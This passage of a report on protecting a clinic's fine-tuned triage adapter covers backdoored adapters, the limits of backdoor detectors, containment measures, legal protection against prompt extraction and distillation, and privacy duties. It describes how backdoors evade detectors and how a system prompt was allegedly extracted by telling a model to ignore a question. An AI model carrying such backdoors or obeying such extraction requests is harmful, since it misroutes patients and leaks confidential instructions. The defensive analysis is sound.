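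An adapter that fails a test can sometimes be repaired. Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained their malicious adapters on the rounded base with at most 256 trusted examples, which reduced the attack's average success rate to between 0 and 6 per cent. Retraining probably worked here but not for Dong and colleagues because these attacks had no secret trigger, so ordinary examples could bring out the model's mistakes and training could correct them. Deleting the smallest 30 per cent of the adapter's numbers left the attack's success rate at 68 to 99 per cent.

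#### Detectors and their limits

Some detectors, such as PEFTGuard (Sun and others, 2025), look for backdoors in the weights without running the model. Lelle's experiments suggest that it is hard to build one that works across models. A simple statistic, which measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over its matrices, perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its area under the ROC curve was only 0.65, because differences between ordinary training runs obscured the effect of the backdoor.

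The alarm threshold didn't carry over between ranks either. Set for rank 16, it missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A recipient can read the rank from the file and adjust the threshold, but only after training a collection of clean and backdoored adapters for that rank and base model. The compression attack would be harder still, because the malicious adapters' weights were almost the same size as the honest ones'. (That comparison used three simple statistics, and a trained detector might pick up more.)

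Lelle got better results by running the model with many different phrases placed before the input and looking for phrases that changed its answers unusually often. This detector worked on the larger model and on a different model family without new thresholds. It found every backdoored adapter when the phrases included words close to the trigger. When they didn't, it found 83 to 87 per cent, with no false alarms. It did worse on a trigger made of common words, for which one of its two measurements failed completely. A recipient can't list phrases close to a trigger they have never seen, so a clean result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

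#### Limiting the damage

Since no check catches everything, the clinic should limit what the model can do if the adapter turns out to be malicious. For models that operate other software, Dong and colleagues recommend filtering the output or running the model in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the system. The sorter needs no access to files, the internet or patients' records, and the portal already discards anything except a class name. If the sorter has no such access, a malicious adapter could do harm only by putting messages in the wrong class.

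That could still hurt someone, so urgent messages need a second route. The portal can send any message that mentions chest pain or trouble breathing to a nurse, whatever the sorter decides. A nurse can also reread 20 randomly chosen non-urgent messages each working day. If 1 per cent of those messages are really urgent, the chance of finding at least one in a week is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

and after three weeks it is about 95 per cent. A backdoor that affects one message in 10,000 would probably escape this check for years.

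### Checklist for publishing

1. Finish the privacy audit first, because nobody can recall the file.
2. Train any mark on invented inputs, with responses that a neutral party picks at random, and then measure accuracy again.
3. Before release, deposit dated hashes of the adapter, the test inputs and any secret matrices.
4. Test the mark after pruning, further training, merging and 4-bit rounding, and on several unrelated models.
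5. Publish in a format that can't run code, sign the file, and name the exact base model and the configurations tested.
6. State that the adapter contains an ownership mark, without revealing the inputs, so that recipients who find unusual behaviour can ask about it.

### Checklist for accepting

1. Identify the publisher and verify the signature with a key from a separate source.
2. Refuse files that can run code.
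3. Download the base model from its own publisher and check its hash.
4. Test the adapter on the exact base, rounding method, prompt and merge that will go into service, with separate results for each rare or dangerous kind of input.
5. Repeat the safety tests after every merge, update or change of rounding method.
6. Run a detector if one exists for that base model and rank, but don't treat a clean result as proof.
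7. Give the model no more access than its job needs, and keep a way to catch its worst errors that doesn't depend on the adapter.

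## What law and contracts protect

A practice that trains a copy of the sorter on a year of ordinary answers does not bypass any technical barrier. The clinic's ability to object depends on the law where it operates, and even more on what it did and put in writing beforehand. Most court cases so far are American, while the European Union has the most developed duties to people whose information appears in training data.

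| Legal tool | What it can protect | Against whom | What the owner must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Unpublished weights, prompts and sorted messages | Anyone who obtains them by improper means, or knowingly uses what someone else took | Take reasonable measures to keep them secret |
| Copyright | The wording of a prompt that a person wrote | Anyone who copies the wording | Register the work, if the owner is American and wants to sue in the US |
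| Contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Only those who agreed | Get the agreement before giving access |
| Computer misuse law | The system itself | People who enter without permission | Set up a barrier, or clearly refuse access |

### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A 2016 EU directive has a similar test. An unpublished adapter should pass if the clinic restricts who can open the file, logs access and has staff sign confidentiality agreements. Publishing the adapter ends this protection permanently.

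If an employee emails the adapter to a new employer, the clinic has a clear claim against the employee but a harder one against the new employer. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed X.AI's suit over code that former staff had allegedly taken to OpenAI. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The clinic would need evidence against the new employer itself, which could include finding the clinic's mark in that employer's model.

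Written prompts are a harder case. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which sells a medical question-answering tool, sued its rival Pathway Medical for allegedly tricking the tool into revealing its system prompt. One of the alleged requests asked about a drug's side effects, told the model to ignore that question, and then asked for the prompt. According to Gershenson and Pope (2026) in *Trade Secrets 2026*, a court would have had to decide whether anyone could readily obtain the prompt by proper means, and whether OpenEvidence had done enough to protect it. Bloomberg Law noted at the time that easy extraction may show that a prompt was never secret.

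No court answered either question. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after Doximity, another rival, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a similar suit against Veracity Health about a week later. In the remaining suit, against Doximity, OpenEvidence gave up its trade secret claims. The judge allowed its claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*.

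An owner should therefore not count on trade secret law to protect a prompt. A defendant could cite the survey in which 89 per cent of applications leaked their prompts to argue that prompts are easy to obtain. The owner's best reply would be that this attacker used a false identity or got round a working filter, so the clinic should keep records of its filters and account checks.

#### Copying through queries

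The Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly allows reverse engineering, and making a functional copy looks a lot like reverse engineering. The EU directive likewise lets people study a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid duty, such as a contract term, forbids it.

An American trade secret case, *Compulife Software v. Newman*, gives owners some hope. Tiwari applies it to distillation in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The defendants had hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website and used them to build a competing service. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret. It reasoned that Compulife had implicitly let the public take as many quotes as a person could collect by hand, and that using a bot to take far more could be improper. In 2024, the court confirmed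 that the collection was improper and repeated that conduct can be improper without breaking any other law.

Tiwari points out two differences between the Compulife case and distillation. A paying customer who distills a model has express permission to send queries. The 2024 court also noted that the defendants could not have collected the quotes without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code.

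Scale also matters for the clinic. The neighbouring practice collects its answers over a year of normal use, and its staff could send the messages by hand. *Compulife* would help the clinic more against someone who used fictitious practices to collect as many answers in a few days.

### Copyright

A staff-written prompt of a page or more can qualify for copyright as a piece of writing. Copyright covers the wording but not the rules it expresses. Someone who infers the clinic's rules from its answers and writes them down in new words copies nothing that copyright protects. The prompt-stealing attacks described earlier usually produced prompts of this kind, which behaved like the originals but were worded differently.

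Answers get even less protection. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in March 2026. Tiwari concludes that the outputs a copier collects are free to take. That goes a little further than the ruling, because the applicant had named a machine as the only author, and a person who substantially edits an output can own the edits. The difference doesn't matter for the sorter, because a single word such as "billing" can't be copyrighted.

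Whether copyright protects trained weights is unsettled. The clinic's staff choose the examples and the settings, but software computes all 6.8 million numbers, so the claim to human authorship is weak. Weights can also infringe other people's copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model. The same month, England's High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that a model that stores no images is not itself an infringing copy. Both were first-instance rulings. The Munich ruling is relevant to an owner who trains on licensed manuals or textbooks.

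US copyright law also prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a work. In December 2025, a judge ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis had not shown that instructions for bots to stay off its websites were such a measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). An instruction in a prompt to keep the prompt secret might fail for the same reason. A filter that blocks leaks seems more likely to qualify.

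### Contract

The clinic can require customers to agree not to train a model on its answers. The large AI companies already ban customers from using outputs to train competing systems. Unlike trade secret law, a contract doesn't require the answers to be secret, and it can apply to a medical practice that sends only its own patients' messages at a normal rate.

However, a contract binds only the parties to it. If the practice gives its saved answers to a software company, the clinic can't sue the company for breach of contract, because the company never promised anything. The large providers have this problem too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers who buy logs of conversations that other people had with a model through legitimate accounts. The clinic should also forbid customers to pass answers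 on for training. This still doesn't bind the company, but it makes the practice liable for the loss and gives it a reason to refuse to share the answers.

Breach is also hard to prove. A functional copy does not contain the marks in the adapter's weights, and two sorters may agree closely just because nurses at both clinics sort messages in much the same way. The contract can let an independent expert inspect how a customer trained a competing sorter if the clinic has good reason to suspect copying.

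#### Licences that come with the base model

The clinic must also comply with the licence of its base model. If that is a Llama 3 model, Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a model built on it to include a copy of the licence and start the new model's name with "Llama". The naming rule covers any distributed model that someone used Llama to create or fine-tune, even though one could argue that an adapter file isn't a derivative of the model because it contains none of Meta's weights. Complying takes almost no effort. Base models under the Apache 2.0 licence impose far fewer conditions.

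The clinic can attach its own conditions to the adapter as long as they don't conflict with the base model's licence. OpenRAIL licences, for example, forbid certain uses, require every recipient to pass those restrictions on, and count models distilled from the original's outputs as derivatives. If a court decides that weights have no copyright, such terms will bind only people who accepted them as a contract, so the clinic should have people accept the licence before they can download the file.

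### Computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation covers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use part of a system does not break this law by using that part for an improper purpose. Tiwari applies this reasoning to distillation, because a customer with a valid account uses the service as designed.

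Gaining access by deception may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into its tool. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's AI shopping agent had entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI, which Amazon's terms required. On 9 March 2026, a judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed under the Act and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The ruling is not final, but it suggests that terms on who or what may enter an account can matter even when the account is genuine.

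The clinic's check of each new practice therefore also has legal value. Someone who invents a practice to pass the check has obtained access by fraud, which is much easier to prove than what they later did with the answers.

### Bills on distillation

As of early December 2026, the United States had no statute on distillation, though several bills were pending in Congress. In April, Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. In August, four senators from both parties introduced the *BLADE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

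Both bills follow the large extraction campaigns against US companies, and they define a "model extraction attack" in almost the same words. It means taking the capabilities of a closed model without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The taking must also do at least one of the following:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
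- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, coordination between accounts, or how the queries fit another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the owner's terms doesn't count.

Both bills would create a public list of attackers. As introduced, the House bill would let officials vote on whether to restrict exports to an attacker and would let the President freeze its assets. The Senate bill would require both measures, although the President could waive them in the national interest.

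Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated possible text for the annual defence bill in November that included parts of the BLADE Act. A few days later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved three measures for that bill, all about chips. The BLADE Act was not among them. If neither distillation bill passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

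A third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would impose no penalties. It would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

None of this would help the clinic against the neighbouring practice. The two bills with penalties apply only to foreign copiers of American-owned models. Tiwari criticises this gap and proposes a federal law against systematic extraction by paying customers, with exceptions for research, interoperability testing and competitive benchmarking.

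#### The dispute over the bills

Supporters mainly want to protect investment. One sponsor of the October bill told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that staying ahead is extremely expensive for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets Chinese companies evade export controls on chips by copying models they could not have trained. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends that the government go further and link its distillation policy with access to advanced chips.

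Some critics support the bill's aim but object to its drafting. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the House bill a strong starting point but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A Taiwanese report, 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. Another objection is that the public list might rest on what AI companies disclose, without independent checks. The proposed remedies are to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing, and to protect open models and safety research explicitly.

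Another objection is that the companies asking for protection built their own models on other people's work. Tom's Hardware mentions the pirated books and scraped articles in their training data. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used a Chinese model to generate some of its early training data.

The critics seem right about the third item in the bills' definition. Javaheri and colleagues copied Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test whether defences against distillation work. A university outside the US that repeated the experiment under its own name, with a paid account, could count as an attacker if the provider's terms forbade such training. The Senate bill would then require sanctions unless the President waived them. A rule limited to fraud and evasion would still cover the 24,000 fake accounts that Anthropic reported, but it would not cover purchased conversation logs.

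### Duties to people in the training data

The clinic's patients have rights regardless of what the clinic agrees with its customers. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data and places extra restrictions on health data. If someone can extract patients' data from the adapter, the GDPR may apply to the adapter too, and publishing the adapter would disclose that data to everyone who downloads it.

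According to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

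The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. An adapter would be hard to defend if an audit could identify even a few patients with near certainty.

Differential privacy can help to make the case, depending on ε. Suppose a relative thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone's messages were in the training data. Those are odds of 1 to 9. Ignoring δ, the adapter can multiply the odds by at most e^ε:

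- at ε = 1, the relative's estimate can rise to at most 23 per cent
- at ε = 8, it can rise to 99.7 per cent.

A regulator might well ask whether even 23 per cent is insignificant for an adapter from an addiction service. The clinic would have a stronger case if it could also show that real attacks fall far short of the limit.

The opinion lists the kinds of evidence that regulators should look at, including the choice of training data, steps to reduce it, privacy methods in training, tests against known attacks, and documentation. For the clinic's adapter, the file should contain:

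- where the messages came from, and what the clinic removed before training
- the training objective, ε and δ, and whether the guarantee covers a message or a patient
- the results of membership and extraction attacks on the adapter and base together, with separate results for a portal user and a downloader
- the messages that did worst in those tests, and what the clinic did about them
- the date of the tests and a plan to repeat them when better attacks appear.

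Later developments make the answer depend more on who holds the model. In *EDPS v. SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for the organisation that holds the key without being personal for every recipient. By analogy, an adapter might be personal data for a clinic that still has the messages, but not for a downloader who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This reasoning doesn't cover a downloader who can run a successful membership attack. In guidance published in July 2025, the French regulator CNIL asks developers to analyse and document whether the GDPR applies to their model.

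Under the opinion, someone who deploys another organisation's model should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. Before the clinic merges a stranger's adapter with its own, it should therefore ask where that adapter's training data came from.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for this: the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training computation.

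A common estimate for training is six operations per weight per token. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose the clinic trains on 20,000 messages three times each, at 300 tokens per message including the instructions, or 18 million tokens in total:

- original model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one-third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- clinic's adapter: 6 × 8 billion × 18 million ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁷

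The clinic is about 280,000 times below the threshold. The true gap is somewhat larger, because LoRA skips some of the computation for the frozen weights. Even if the clinic counted the audit copy and all 16 reference adapters, it would still be more than 15,000 times below the threshold.

If the clinic can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, it can use a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act classes as a systemic risk. An ordinary LoRA run uses far less computation than either figure.

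The rest of the Act can still apply to the sorter even though it falls below the threshold. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triage of emergency patients, and software that picks out urgent symptoms may be close to that. This classification doesn't depend on computation, so the clinic should get legal advice on how practices will use the urgent class.

### What the clinic should have in writing

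The clinic's agreement with its host should bind the host to its answers about staff access, encryption keys, export and deletion. It should also require the host to use the adapter and the messages only to run the service, to report any break-in promptly, and to get the clinic's approval before passing data to another company.

If the GDPR applies, the clinic must in any case have a written agreement on how the host processes patients' data.

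Each practice that uses the sorter should agree to a training ban that doesn't restrict normal care. For example, the practice may keep the class names in patients' records and use them for treatment, but may not use them, or let anyone else use them, to train a model that sorts patients' messages. It should also agree to use one account in its own name, not to try to extract the prompt or identify people in the training data, and to accept inspection if there is reasonable suspicion of a breach. The clinic can offer researchers written permission to test the sorter.

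The clinic also has obligations to these practices, because it handles their patients' messages on their behalf. The contract should say that the clinic keeps fingerprints for up to 30 days to detect copying, and that it won't train on a practice's messages unless the practice agrees and the law allows it.

Anyone who downloads the adapter should accept a licence that names the base model, passes on its terms and bans attempts to identify patients. The licence should list the uses the clinic has tested and state whether recipients may distil, merge or sell the adapter. The clinic should also ask recipients for a contact address so that it can warn them if a later audit finds that the adapter leaks.
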